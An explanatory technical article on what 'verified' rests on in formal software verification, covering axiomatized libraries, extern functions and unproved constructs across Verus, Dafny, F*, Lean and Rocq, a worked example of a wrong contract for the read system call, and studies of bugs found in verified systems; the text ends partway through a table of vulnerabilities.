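# Trusted assumptions beneath machine-checked code: axiomatized libraries, extern functions and verifier bugs

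## What does a verifier's "verified" rest on?

Formal verification of software means proving that a program meets its *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must do, and having a machine check the proof. Unlike testing, which runs the program on chosen inputs, a proof covers every permitted input. The tool that checks the program against its specification is called a *verifier*. The best-known verifiers include Dafny, a programming language with a verifier built in; Verus, which checks Rust programs; and F\*, a language that researchers have used to produce cryptographic code for Firefox and Linux.

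When a verifier reports success, the result holds for the running program only if the program's *trusted computing base* is correct. This is everything the result depends on that the proof does not itself check. Its parts include the library functions, which must behave as described, the verifier, which must work, and the compiler, which must translate the program faithfully. In lecture notes from OPLSS, a summer school on programming languages, "trusted" means "assumed to be correct," not trustworthy.

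### Contracts and verification conditions

Verifiers of this kind check a program one function at a time. Each function has a *contract*, which consists of a precondition (what the function requires of its caller) and a postcondition (what it guarantees on return). *Preconditions (requires clauses)*, a chapter of the Verus tutorial, gives the example of `octuple`, a function that multiplies a number by 8 by doubling it three times. Its argument and result are signed 8-bit integers, which range from −128 to 127. Verus rejects the function if it has no contract, because an argument of 100 would overflow at the first doubling. The programmer adds the precondition −16 ≤ x < 16 and the postcondition that the result equals 8x, and the function passes. Verus then reports an error if a caller passes 20, and a caller that passes 10 can rely on getting 80.

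While checking the caller, Verus uses only the contract of `octuple` and ignores its body. This keeps large programs manageable, because each function needs only the contracts of the functions it calls. It also lets unproved claims in, because the caller's proof succeeds even if nobody has checked the body of `octuple`.

From code and contracts the verifier produces *verification conditions*, logical formulas whose truth would establish that the code meets its contracts. Simplified, the one for `octuple` is:

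> For every integer x with −16 ≤ x < 16, the values 2x, 4x and 8x all lie between −128 and 127, and the returned value 4x + 4x equals 8x.

The lower bound is tight, since −16 yields exactly −128. The caller has two shorter conditions: 10 must satisfy the precondition, and if n = 8 · 10, then n must equal 80. The second condition assumes the postcondition of `octuple`, n = 8 · 10.

*Specification and Verification of Object-Oriented Software* (Leino, 2016) explains how to build a verifier that generates such formulas for Dafny. The tool first translates the program into a simpler intermediate language, Boogie. It then computes *weakest preconditions* by starting from what must be true at the end of the function and working backwards, statement by statement, to the least that must be true at the beginning. The last step is to show that the contract's precondition guarantees this condition.

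### From source to binary

Verus performs three translations before it produces the tutorial's one-line report on `octuple`. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes them. Verus translates the Rust compiler's internal representation of the program into its own language (VIR), then into a second language closer to logic (AIR), and finally into queries for Z3. Z3 is an *SMT solver*, an automatic prover for formulas that mix logic with arithmetic and similar theories.

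Verus sends Z3 the negation of the claim to be proved, so Z3 in effect searches for an x that satisfies the precondition but violates one of the function's guarantees. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", no such x exists, and Verus accepts the function once every query for it has returned that result. F\* encodes its proof obligations in the same negated form.

Solvers often fail to settle a query. Verus' *SMT solving and automation* explains that no algorithm can decide every such formula, and that Z3 may run out of time on a true one. This kind of failure takes up the programmer's time but never produces a false proof. A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to notice because it looks exactly like a proof. Philipp points out that a "satisfiable" answer can come with a concrete counterexample that anyone can check, while "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect.

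A second route turns the same source into an executable. Verus erases the contracts and assertions, the Rust compiler translates the rest into machine code, and the linker joins it to the *runtime*, the support code for tasks like memory allocation and input/output. The executable prints that the answer is 80. It contains no trace of the contract, so no check runs if something outside the verified code breaks a precondition.

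Dafny's toolchain splits in the same way. One path goes through Boogie to Z3, and the other translates the program into C#, Rust or another language, whose own tools then produce the binary. Nobody has proved Dafny's standard verifier or compiler correct, and Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, note that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both. A *soundness bug* in a verifier is a fault that lets it accept something false. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) counts both the translation and the target language's tools as part of Dafny's trusted computing base. The two paths share only the source text, so Z3 checks formulas derived from that text, while different software produces the binary that the user runs.

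### The verdict as a conditional

Written out in full, then, "verified" is shorthand for an implication:

> If assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ hold, and the tools are correct, then the program meets its specification on every permitted input.

Stronger tools reduce the assumptions behind a proof, but none eliminates them. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that if it compiles a program successfully and the source runs without undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves observably as the source does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines what could still go wrong, such as an inaccurate formal model of C or of the processor. *Verified Software Toolchain* (Appel, 2011) sets out a more ambitious plan, in which machine-checked proofs cover the program analyzer, the compiler and everything else down to machine language.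 The trusted base would then contain only the formal description of what each machine instruction does, which is still an assumption about a physical chip.

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) discusses HACL\*, a cryptographic library that he and colleagues verified in F\*. He cautions that a proof about the F\* source is not an unconditional proof about the deployed executable, because users must also trust F\*, two compiler stages, the system libraries and any unverified code around the library. HACL\* has also twice had a wrong or incomplete specification. This is a separate problem, because the program can then do the wrong thing even when every assumption holds.

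The assumptions come from two places. An author writes some of them into the source. Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* describes several ways to do this, all of which make Verus accept a statement or a function's contract without proof. The `octuple` program has one function whose contract is accepted this way, the one that prints the answer. Verus checks that callers pass it a number from −99 to 99 but does not examine its body, which makes it an *extern function* in the general sense of the term. Somebody chose each of these assumptions, and a text search of the source can find them.

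A "verified" result also depends on the verifier translating the program into formulas faithfully, Z3 solving them correctly, and the compiler preserving the program's meaning. Developers accept these assumptions when they install the tools. The assumptions aren't written in the program, and they are the same for every program the tools process.

A verified function may also have unverified callers. Verus' *Calling verified code from unverified code* leaves it to the developer to make sure those callers respect the function's preconditions. The assumption is then about code that the verifier never checks and that may not have been written yet.

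Mario Carneiro, a longtime contributor to the Lean proof assistant, drew up an inventory of both kinds for compiled Lean programs, in a discussion opened by Rute (2023), in *Lean's TCB for executable programs*. He listed eight items:

1. Lean's logic is sound.
2. Lean has turned the typed-in text into the program its author meant, where no proof covers this.
3. Something has properly checked the proofs about the program.
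4. Any outside code substituted for a Lean function matches the Lean definition it replaces.
5. Lean's compiler preserves meaning when it produces C.
6. The C compiler preserves meaning in turn.
7. The hardware and operating system worked properly during all of this.
8. They work properly again when the program runs.

Jason Rute suggested that item 4 was probably one of the biggest areas of trust. Carneiro answered that every item is complicated to ensure, but that item 4 is at least easy to enumerate. He added that even with infinite effort, verifying software could eliminate only items 4, 5 and 6.

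### Solvers and kernels

Verifiers differ most in which component does the final check of a proof. Dafny and Verus accept the solver's answer, and F\* does the same for most of its proofs. As a result, *A Capsule Summary of F* states, a user has to trust the combination of F\* and Z3.

Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle pass every finished proof through a *kernel*, a small core program that only checks proofs. In Rocq, the user builds a proof with *tactics*, commands that may run elaborate searches. The tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument, and the kernel checks that this term proves the stated theorem. A faulty tactic can waste time or produce a bad proof term, but a correct kernel will reject the bad term. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool calls outside provers, and Isabelle then rebuilds the argument inside its own logic, so users don't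 have to trust those provers.

This reduces how much must be trusted, but only for one part of the list. A kernel is still software and can have bugs. It checks the proof, not the compiler, so Carneiro's inventory for a kernel-based system still has eight items. He thought the list for Rocq was much the same, with a code extractor and the OCaml compiler in place of Lean's compiler and the C compiler. A kernel also can't check whether an *axiom*, a statement accepted without proof, is true. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on so that people can audit them, but Lean's *Axioms* warns that false or mutually inconsistent axioms undermine the proofs built on them.

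### The 16-byte header

An assumption can fail even when every tool works correctly. Suppose a team verifies a parser for a network protocol. Each message starts with a 16-byte header, and the header's last four bytes give the length of what follows. The parser fetches the header by calling `read`, the standard Unix system call for reading bytes from a file or connection, with a 16-byte buffer and a byte count of 16.

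The verifier cannot examine the operating system, so somebody writes a contract for `read` by hand. An *axiomatized model* is a set of unproved contracts that stands in for a library, a system call or a processor instruction. In this team's model, `read` always returns all 16 bytes.

The real `read` call does not guarantee this. According to the Linux manual's *read(2)*, returning fewer bytes than requested is not an error. It can happen near the end of a file, on a pipe or terminal with little data waiting, or when a signal interrupts the call. POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow, requires only that the count not exceed the number of bytes requested, according to *read(3p)* in the POSIX Programmer's Manual.

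When the call returns 10, only the first ten bytes of the buffer are new. The other six still hold the end of the previous header, including its length, because the parser reuses the buffer. The parser takes that old length for the current one and cuts the stream in the wrong place.

The proof passed and contains no error. Its verification condition has the form "if `read` returned 16 bytes, then the parser interprets the header correctly", and that formula is valid. In this run `read` did not return 16 bytes, so the theorem does not apply. Z3 and the compiler both worked correctly, and a Lean or Rocq kernel given the same model would also have accepted the proof. Even a branch to handle short reads would not have exposed the problem during verification, because the branch is unreachable under the model and a verifier will accept almost any code inside it.

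A faithful contract must cover memory as well as the returned number. Appel treats a system call as an operation on a set of memory locations, carried out by an "oracle" outside the program's rules of execution. The contract for `read` must therefore allow an error or any count from 0 to 16, and guarantee new data only in that many bytes at the start of the buffer. The parser fails verification against that contract until it handles partial headers.

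### seL4's published assumptions

seL4's developers have proved the C code of their microkernel (the small privileged core of an operating system) correct against a specification. On some processor architectures, the proof extends to the compiled binary. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions that remain, and few projects state their trusted base as plainly.

| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted |
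|---|---|
| Assembly | About 340 lines of ARM assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct hardware access, are correct |
| Hardware | The machine works to its specification, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Hardware management | The assembly code handles the processor's caches correctly, including the one for address translation |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a consistent initial state |
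| Virtual memory | The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally |
| Direct memory access | No device writes to memory behind the processor's back, or those that can do so behave |
| Side channels | For the confidentiality proof only: the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak |

The listed assumptions differ in kind. The assembly and boot code total roughly 1,500 lines, which a person can review. The proof carries over to a system built on seL4 only if the builder verifies the driver of every device that uses direct memory access. The developers acknowledge that the side-channel assumption is currently false and that the confidentiality result does not cover timing channels.

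The verification also assumes, separately from the main list, that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. The developers think both assumptions are unlikely to fail and advise worried readers to look at the main list first.

The project's earlier paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. The compiler is no longer among the assumptions. On supported architectures, with the right build settings, automatic tools now check the compiled binary against the C source. That check relies partly on the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR, which the developers say give less assurance than Isabelle does. This is an improvement, but this step now requires trust in the solvers instead of the compiler.

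The parser's developers could keep a list in the same style. It would have to include the operating system, and one entry would be "`read` always returns all 16 bytes". Anyone who checked the manual page could quickly see that this is false. The error is harder to notice in the source code, where the claim is one contract among many and has the same syntax as the ones the verifier has proved.

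## How are unproved assumptions written into verified code?

Every verifier has a construct that lets programmers state what a system call such as `read` does and rely on that statement without proof. They can do the same for processor instructions, which have no source code, and for existing libraries that nobody has time to verify. In the documentation for HAMR, a toolchain for embedded systems, *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification* gives more mundane examples, such as helper functions that write log messages. Code of this kind is checked only by testing.

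Developers also use these constructs for proofs they haven't finished. They assume a claim, check that the rest of the proof works, and prove the claim afterwards. Sometimes the code is already correct and only the proof is missing. Verus' *Calling unverified code from verified code* shows a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers correctly, under a correct contract. Verus would reject it because it has no *loop invariants*, the formulas that must hold on every pass through the loop. The marker `external_body` makes Verus skip the body and accept the contract, whether or not the loop is correct.

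### The extern contract as an axiom

The caller of `octuple` relied on its postcondition whatever its body contained, and the Dafny manual gives the same rule for lemmas. For a function f with precondition P and postcondition Q, the caller's proof uses this statement:

> For every x and y, if P(x) holds and f(x) returns y, then Q(x, y) holds.

The verifier proves an ordinary function's specification from its body, but it accepts an extern function's specification without proof. It uses both in exactly the same way when checking callers, so the extern specification works as an axiom. Because the specification covers every input, one line about `read` becomes part of the proof of every function that calls `read`, including functions in files that the line's author has never opened.

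The verifier still enforces the precondition. *Verified programming in F\**, an early tutorial, uses this to impose a security policy on file access. It gives the operating system's file operations preconditions that allow writing only to one temporary file and reading only from that file and a README. Code that tries to read any other file fails verification.

### The constructs in five tools

The table lists the main constructs in current use. In each row, "still checked" refers to the construct itself and the code around it.

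| Construct | Taken on trust | Still checked | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus `assume` | One formula at one point | The rest of the function | The surrounding code, with no test of the formula |
| Verus `external_body` | The function's contract | Callers' preconditions, Rust's types | The body as written |
| Verus `assume_specification` | A contract for an existing function | Matching signature, callers' preconditions | The library's own code |
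| Verus `external` | For a function, nothing directly | That verified code does not use it | The function as written |
| Dafny `assume` | One formula at one point | The rest of the method | The surrounding code, with no test of the formula |
| Dafny `{:axiom}` | The postcondition of a lemma or method | That the contract makes sense, callers' preconditions | Nothing for a lemma, since lemmas exist only for proofs |
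| Dafny `{:extern}` | The contract | Callers' preconditions | Code in the target language |
| Dafny function or method without a body | Its postcondition, if it has one | Callers' preconditions | Nothing, until someone supplies code |
| Dafny `{:verify false}` | The whole declaration | Types, callers' preconditions | The body as written |
| F\* `assume val` | That something of the stated type exists | Every use of the name | Separately written code, if the program needs any |
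| F\* `admit` | Whatever remains to be proved at that point | What comes before it | The surrounding code |
| F\* module with solver queries admitted | Every claim F\* would have sent to Z3 | Basic types | The module as written |
| Lean `axiom` | A statement, or the existence of a value | That it is well formed, and each proof that uses it | Nothing |
| Lean `sorry` | Whatever proof or value is missing | The rest of the proof | Lean refuses by default to evaluate code that depends on it |
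| Lean `extern`, `implemented_by` | That the replacement matches the Lean definition | Proofs about the Lean definition | The replacement |
| Lean `native_decide` | The answer from a compiled computation | How the proof uses that answer | The computation, while Lean checks the file |
| Rocq `Axiom`, `Admitted` | A statement, or the existence of a value | That it is well formed, and each proof that uses it | Nothing, unless it stands for a computation |
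| Rocq `Extract Constant` | That the supplied code fits the axiom | Almost nothing | The supplied code |

In Verus, `assume_specification` attaches an assumed contract to a function someone else wrote. The contract can be in a different package from the function, provided it is visible wherever the function is. Verus accepts only one such contract per function. Its standard library, vstd, contains many such contracts for the Rust standard library, and a program that imports vstd in the usual way gets them all. Developers who import it this way therefore rely on these assumptions even if they have never written one themselves.

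The marker `external` makes Verus ignore an item entirely. Verus reports an error if verified code calls an ignored function, so the marker alone adds no assumption about that function. The assumption usually enters when the developer calls the ignored function from an `external_body` function, because the contract of this wrapper then depends on what the ignored function does.

An `external_body` contract can cover more than the returned value. Verus' *Attributes* describes a marker for *atomic* functions, which must take effect in one indivisible step. Verus normally checks that the body meets this requirement, but if the function is also marked `external_body`, Verus assumes that it does. The atomic types in vstd rely on this assumption.

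Dafny offers a choice of keywords when a call can report failure. With `assert`, the verifier must prove that the call succeeds. With `assume`, the verifier assumes success and the compiled program does not test it. With `expect`, the verifier also assumes success, but the compiler adds a test that halts the program if the call failed. In the header parser, using `expect` to check that `read` returned 16 bytes would turn a silent misreading into a crash, which is much easier to find.

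Dafny's verifier can accept a loop that has invariants but no body, because it skips the proof that the body preserves them. The compiler then rejects the program, so the gap can't reach a user. `{:verify false}` is more dangerous because the unchecked body compiles and runs. With `{:extern}`, the programmer can give the foreign code's name, and according to Dafny's *Attributes*, the programmer must make sure that these names don't produce malformed code.

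In F\*, a function's type can contain its contract, so a single `assume val` line can introduce a function and its guarantees without proof. It can also introduce something impossible, such as a natural number smaller than 0, an example from the Stack Overflow answer to user1868607 in *assume val and opaque type constructs in f*. `admit` is a coarser way to skip proofs in unfinished work, and an option does the same for every solver query in a module.

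In Lean, `sorry` stands for a missing proof. It uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything, according to the Lean manual. The gap is easy to miss because Lean's editor puts two blue check marks beside a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if a lemma it depends on contains `sorry`. Lean's *Foreign Function Interface* explains, though, that the command for evaluating expressions does not run anything that depends on `sorry` by default, because doing so could cause a crash.

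Other axioms in a proof do not stop a Lean program from running, because the compiler discards proofs. The Lean manual's example is a function that returns the next odd number. The function compiles and runs normally even though its proof depends on three standard axioms. But Lean will not compile a function that uses an axiom as data, because nothing in memory can represent the axiom.

Lean's `extern` and `implemented_by` attributes give one function two implementations. Proofs refer to the Lean definition, while the compiled program runs a replacement, written in C for `extern` and in Lean for `implemented_by`. Programmers usually do this for speed. In the Lean documentation's example, the definition compares two arrays by their contents, and the replacement first checks whether they are the same object in memory. Lean does not check that the two versions agree. If they differ, every theorem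 about the definition remains true but may not describe what the compiled program does. An alternative called `csimp` requires a proof that the two functions are equal, though it doesn't work for replacements that use unsafe operations.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic compiles a test for the statement, runs it, and accepts the answer through an axiom, so Lean can accept a false theorem if a replacement function gives a wrong answer during the test. Up to version 4.28, all `native_decide` proofs shared the axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`; since 4.29.0, Lean has added a separate axiom for each computation.

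The tactic `bv_decide` also depends on compiled code, but in a more limited way. It passes problems about fixed-width binary numbers to an outside solver, which returns a certificate that compiled Lean code then checks. In a Lean community discussion of the new axioms (2026), Kim Morrison suggested telling users that they need not trust the solver, only the code that checks its certificates.

Rocq's `Axiom` declares a statement or a value without proof, and `Admitted` ends an unfinished proof by turning its statement into an axiom. *Extraction*, which translates Rocq programs into languages such as OCaml, drops purely logical axioms with a warning. An axiom that stands for a computation needs real code, which the programmer supplies as a string. Rocq copies this string into the output, and the programmer is responsible for making sure it has the right type. If the programmer supplies no code,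 the output contains an exception labelled "AXIOM TO BE REALIZED".

Some of Rocq's axioms come with the system, including those for machine integers. The Rocq manual's proof that 1 − 1 = 0 for 63-bit integers depends on four axioms. Three introduce the integer type, subtraction and an equality test, and the fourth states that the test is correct. During extraction, a standard module maps these operations to OCaml functions.

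### Trait implementations in Verus

A Rust *trait* is a set of operations that different types can implement. If a developer attaches a contract to a trait defined outside the verified code, Verus assumes that every implementation satisfies it, including future ones. In the Verus manual's example, the contract guarantees that a method returns more than 7, so a verified function can accept any type with this trait and rely on the guarantee. If a developer later adds an unverified type whose method returns 3, the proof no longer applies when the function is used with that type, even though the function hasn't changed.

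Each Rust type can define equality as it likes, so Verus's standard library makes its guarantee about equality conditional on `obeys_eq_spec`, the property that a type satisfies the equality specification. The library proves this property for integers and booleans. For any other type, the property is left unknown, and the guarantee does not apply until a developer assumes the property for that type.

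Marking a trait implementation `external` carries a different risk. Verus ignores the implementation, but the Rust compiler still uses it, and Verus relies on the compiler for some checks. The manual's example is a one-line implementation of `Send`, the trait for types whose values can safely move to another thread. Rust normally rejects a program that moves any other value between threads. The implementation lifts that restriction for one type, and because it is marked `unsafe`, the compiler does not check that values of that type are safe to move.

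The ignored line therefore changes which programs pass both checks. If the type is not actually safe to move, two threads can interfere with each other in code that has passed. A reviewer who looks only for unproved contracts will miss this assumption, because the line has no precondition or postcondition. This is why the Verus manual calls for more care here than with an ignored function.

### How far an assumption spreads

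An `assume`, `admit` or `sorry` appears in a single proof, but other proofs can depend on it. Suppose the proof of the parser's `fetch_header` function contains one `assume`. When the verifier checks the functions that call `fetch_header`, it uses only that function's contract, which looks like any proved contract. The callers' proofs therefore depend on the assumption, and so do the proofs of their own callers. A text search finds the `assume` but not the functions that rely on it.

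An extern contract has a wider reach from the start because it directly affects every caller. A contract for a common library function can affect a whole project, and if it is in a shared package, it affects other projects too. An F\* option that admits a module's solver queries applies to the whole module, and other modules then rely on its unproved contracts. In Lean, a wrong replacement function normally affects only running programs, but one use of `native_decide` that runs it can bring the error into the proofs.

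A global axiom declared in Lean or Rocq is available to every later proof in scope, but if it is false, it can undermine only the proofs that use it, directly or through a lemma.

### Four models of `read`

The proof of the header parser shows that it behaves correctly for every outcome that the assumed model of `read` allows. The proof therefore covers the real program if the model allows every outcome that the real `read` can produce.

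A true and precise model keeps M close to R. In the contract below, b is the part of the buffer passed to the call, c is the number of bytes requested and n is the returned value:

> Requires: c is at least 0 and no more than the length of b.
>
> Guarantees: −1 ≤ n ≤ c. If n > 0, the first n bytes of b are the next n bytes of the stream, and the position in the stream advances by n. If n = 0 and c > 0, the stream has ended. If n = −1, an error occurred.

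The contract does not constrain the rest of b, so the original parser, which calls `read` only once, fails verification. The corrected parser calls `read` in a loop. After collecting k bytes, it requests the remaining 16 − k and passes only the unfilled part of the buffer. The loop invariant is that 0 ≤ k ≤ 16 and that the first k bytes of the buffer are the first k bytes of the header. Each successful call adds between 1 and 16 − k bytes, so it preserves the invariant. When k reaches 16, the header is complete. If `read` returns 0 or −1 before then, the parser stops and reports it.

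A true but weak model might guarantee only that −1 ≤ n ≤ c, and nothing about the buffer's contents. M is now much larger than R, and includes an outcome in which `read` returns 16 and fills the buffer with arbitrary bytes. The verifier can still prove that the looping parser never writes past the end of the buffer and makes at most 16 calls, but it can't prove that the parser obtains the right length, even though the code is correct.

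Such a model is safe, because a proof that covers every outcome in M also covers the smaller set R. When the proof fails, the team can return to the manual page and strengthen the contract. The danger is that it may instead delete the length requirement from the parser's specification. The verifier then reports success, and the result is true, but it no longer covers whether the parser reads messages correctly.

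A model of `read` can safely have a weak postcondition, but not a weak precondition. If the precondition omits the requirement that the byte count `c` fit within the buffer, a caller can request 32 bytes with a 16-byte buffer, and the real `read` may write past the end. The model's usual postcondition still applies to that call, so the model is false there.

The model from the original example, in which `read` always returns all 16 bytes, is false but consistent. M contains some real outcomes, such as a full read from an ordinary file, and leaves out others. The proof of the single-call parser is still useful, because the verifier will reject a parser that takes the length from the wrong four bytes. Checking the model for contradictions will not find the mistake, so someone has to compare the model with the real system call.

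Suppose a developer learns about short reads and tries to repair this model. The contract already guarantees n = c, and the developer adds a second postcondition, n < c, intending it as an alternative. Verifiers join separate postconditions with "and", so the contract now requires both. No outcome satisfies both, so M is empty.

The following table shows the verdicts for three parsers against the same specification, which requires the correct length. Only the looping parser is correct.

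| Model of `read` | Single call | Loop | Single call, wrong four bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and precise | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| True but weak | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| False but consistent | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Self-contradictory | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

### Why a contradiction proves everything

The last row follows from how verifiers use their solvers. After a call to the contradictory `read` with c = 16, the verifier has these facts:

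1. n = 16, from the original postcondition.
2. n < 16, from the added one.
3. Therefore 16 < 16, which is false.

To prove any claim Q about the code that follows, the verifier uses the solver to search for values that satisfy facts 1 and 2 but make Q false. No values satisfy both facts, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever Q is. The verifier therefore accepts Q, and it would also accept the opposite of Q. This is a *vacuous proof*, one that succeeds only because its assumptions contradict each other. Proof assistants behave the same way. The Lean manual, for example, declares an axiom that asserts a falsehood and uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

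The contradiction affects only what the verifier checks after the call, so code before the call still gets a real check. A contradiction inside a loop body does not automatically carry over to the code after the loop, because verifiers like Dafny and Verus check that code from the loop's invariant. A function's contract, however, can pass the problem on to callers. If `fetch_header` calls the contradictory `read`, `fetch_header` can pass verification with any postcondition, and its callers will assume that postcondition.

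Contradictions are harder to spot when they apply only to some inputs. Suppose the repaired contract keeps n = c and adds that, near the end of the stream, n equals the number of bytes left. With c = 16, both lines hold if at least 16 bytes remain, but if 10 remain, n must be both 16 and 10. The verifier then accepts anything in the branch that handles a short final message, but still catches mistakes elsewhere.

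Contradictions can also arise between assumptions that each look reasonable. The Lean manual describes a principle, true in some programming languages, that if a function works on lists of any type, changing each element before or after applying the function gives the same result. The principle assumes that the function can't behave differently for different element types. Lean's standard axioms allow a function that does, returning an empty list if the elements are natural numbers and the original list otherwise. Lean can't compile this function, but adding the principle as an axiom would still create a contradiction.

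Ordinary library models can contain similar contradictions. Dafny's *How do I model extern methods that return objects?* considers an external method that imports an object, with a contract that sets the result equal to the value of a Dafny function. A Dafny function always returns the same result for the same argument, so two imports with the argument 5 return the same object. Suppose a colleague then adds the natural guarantee that every import creates a new object. The first import causes no trouble, but the second import with the same argument must return an object that already exists and is also new, and from that point the verifier will accept any assertion. The Dafny documentation recommends instead a predicate that relates the input to the object, which allows two imports to return different objects.

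## What happens when the model of a library or system call is wrong?

The header parser's mistake has occurred in real verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports it in the server of Verdi, a project whose developers had proved their protocol code correct in Rocq. Clients sent requests over TCP, which delivers a stream of bytes without marking where each message ends. The developers assumed that a single call to `recv`, the system call for reading from a network connection, would return a whole request. When it returned only part of one, the server tried to decode the fragment and crashed. The fix is the same loop that the parser needed.

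Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems by reading their code and testing them. IronFleet (34,000 lines, mostly Dafny and C#) and Verdi (54,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml) each make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar (20,000 lines of Rocq and OCaml) stores data with *causal consistency*, which means that a client that can read an effect can also read its cause. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including in the verified protocols. They found none in the protocols and 16 elsewhere. Eleven of the 16 involved the *shim*, the code that connects a verified component to the operating system, the network and other libraries.

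| Place | Bugs | Systems | An assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shim, communication | 5 | Verdi, Chapar | One `recv` call returns a whole request |
| Shim, disk operations | 3 | Verdi | A write to disk either finishes or has no effect |
| Shim, resource limits | 3 | Verdi | A network packet can be as large as necessary |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet, Chapar | The specification rules out repeated execution of a request |
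| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet | A successful build means the prover ran |

### Disks, networks and buffers

Verdi's server logged each event to disk and, after every 1,000 events, saved a snapshot of its whole state so that it could empty the log. The shim erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. If the server crashed between those two steps, it lost the old snapshot's contents, and the log could not restore them because it held only later events. In a related bug, a recovering server that could not open its snapshot file treated the snapshot as missing, although `open` can also fail because too many files are already open. The server then answered clients as if its earlier operations had never happened.

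In Chapar, the wrong assumption was about an OCaml library function that converts a message to bytes and sends it. If the message was too large for a network packet, the function returned an error, but the first part of the message stayed in the library's internal buffer. Chapar's developers did not know this, and the library's documentation did not mention it. A later message could join onto the leftover part and form a packet with a valid format but contents that no client had sent, and other servers would save those contents. OCaml's developers confirmed the problem when Fonseca and colleagues reported it.

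Chapar's servers also exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets, while the algorithm they implemented assumes a reliable network. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one. A client could then see a reply but not the message it answered, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers responded that the guarantee holds if the network has the communication properties stated in their model. That is true of the theorem, but UDP does not have those properties.

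One of Verdi's crashes began in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function calls itself once for each log entry a lagging server missed. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls overflowed the stack and crashed the leading server. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The Verdi and Chapar proofs were not meant to show that servers would keep responding, so these failures did not contradict the theorems. They still matter a great deal to users, because the purpose of running several copies of a server is to keep the service available.

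### IronFleet's specification and build tools

IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in it, but they did find a gap in its specification. A server has to recognise requests it has already carried out, because networks duplicate messages and clients resend them. IronFleet's server did this, but the specification did not require it. The researchers disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. They added a comment to the source explaining this limit.

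Chapar's specification bug was in an example client. The client should have checked that anyone who sees a post announcing a photo can also see the photo. Instead, its assertion checked for the post again, inside a branch that runs only if the post is there, so it could never fail.

Two of the tool bugs together caused IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, to accept every program, including one that asserted `false`. IronFleet's package contained a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, and Z3 crashed when it started. NuBuild ran Dafny on each source file, but it stopped reading Dafny's output at the summary of zero errors, before the later message that the prover had died. It then built the executable.

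The researchers also built a testing toolkit, PK, that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of its test programs link directly to Verdi's shim and leave out the verified code. Another part of the toolkit reorders and duplicates packets, interrupts disk writes and returns errors from system calls. Real operating systems permit all these events, so a shim that fails under them relies on a wrong model.

### Nine years of HACL\*

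Unlike the three distributed systems, which were research prototypes, HACL\* runs in production software. Bhargavan puts its verified F\* source at 245,000 lines, from which the project's tools generate 135,000 lines of lower-level code. The generated code comes with 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs, which are small support functions supplied with KaRaMeL, the compiler from F\* to C. The stubs make up about 1.3 percent of the generated and stub code combined, yet over nine years users found bugs in them more often than the developers found errors in the specifications.

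Bhargavan's example is code that handles *endianness*, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. The number 258 takes two bytes, 1 and 2, and a program that reads them in the opposite order gets 513. The stubs need different code for different platforms, and users found mistakes when they ran HACL\* on platforms that the project's automatic tests did not cover.

For the two specification errors, by contrast, the developers had to change the code as well as the proofs, because they had verified the code against the wrong specification. Bhargavan helped lead the work and gives no total number of bugs, so his account is better evidence of where problems appeared than of how often.

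### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

Bhargavan published this account during a public dispute about newer software. His company, Cryspen, develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and hpke-rs, which implements a standard for encrypting messages with public keys. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Cryspen verifies parts of libcrux by translating Rust to F\* with a tool called hax. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) criticizes hax.

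Each side has a commercial interest. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), sells security audits, and in May 2026 it released hpke-ng, a competitor to hpke-rs. Bhargavan works for Cryspen, the company under criticism, and according to Symbolic Software he wrote the specification file that contains two of the four errors. Some of Kobeissi's pages call Cryspen "CE Labs", which may be its newer name, since Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76234* lists libcrux's vendor as "celabshq".

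Eleven of the thirteen vulnerabilities were new when Kobeissi reported them. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) adds five from other Cryspen projects to these eleven, which gives the total of sixteen in Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026).

The firm's blog posts describe eight of the nine faults in unverified code. The ninth appears to be an endianness bug that Kobeissi lists in the paper.

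| Fault in unverified code | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Wrong arguments in a substitute for a processor instruction | Different keys and signatures on some ARM machines |
| Endianness mismatch between versions for different processors | Decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum ratchet |
| Missing check for an all-zero shared secret in hpke-rs | An attacker can force a predictable secret |
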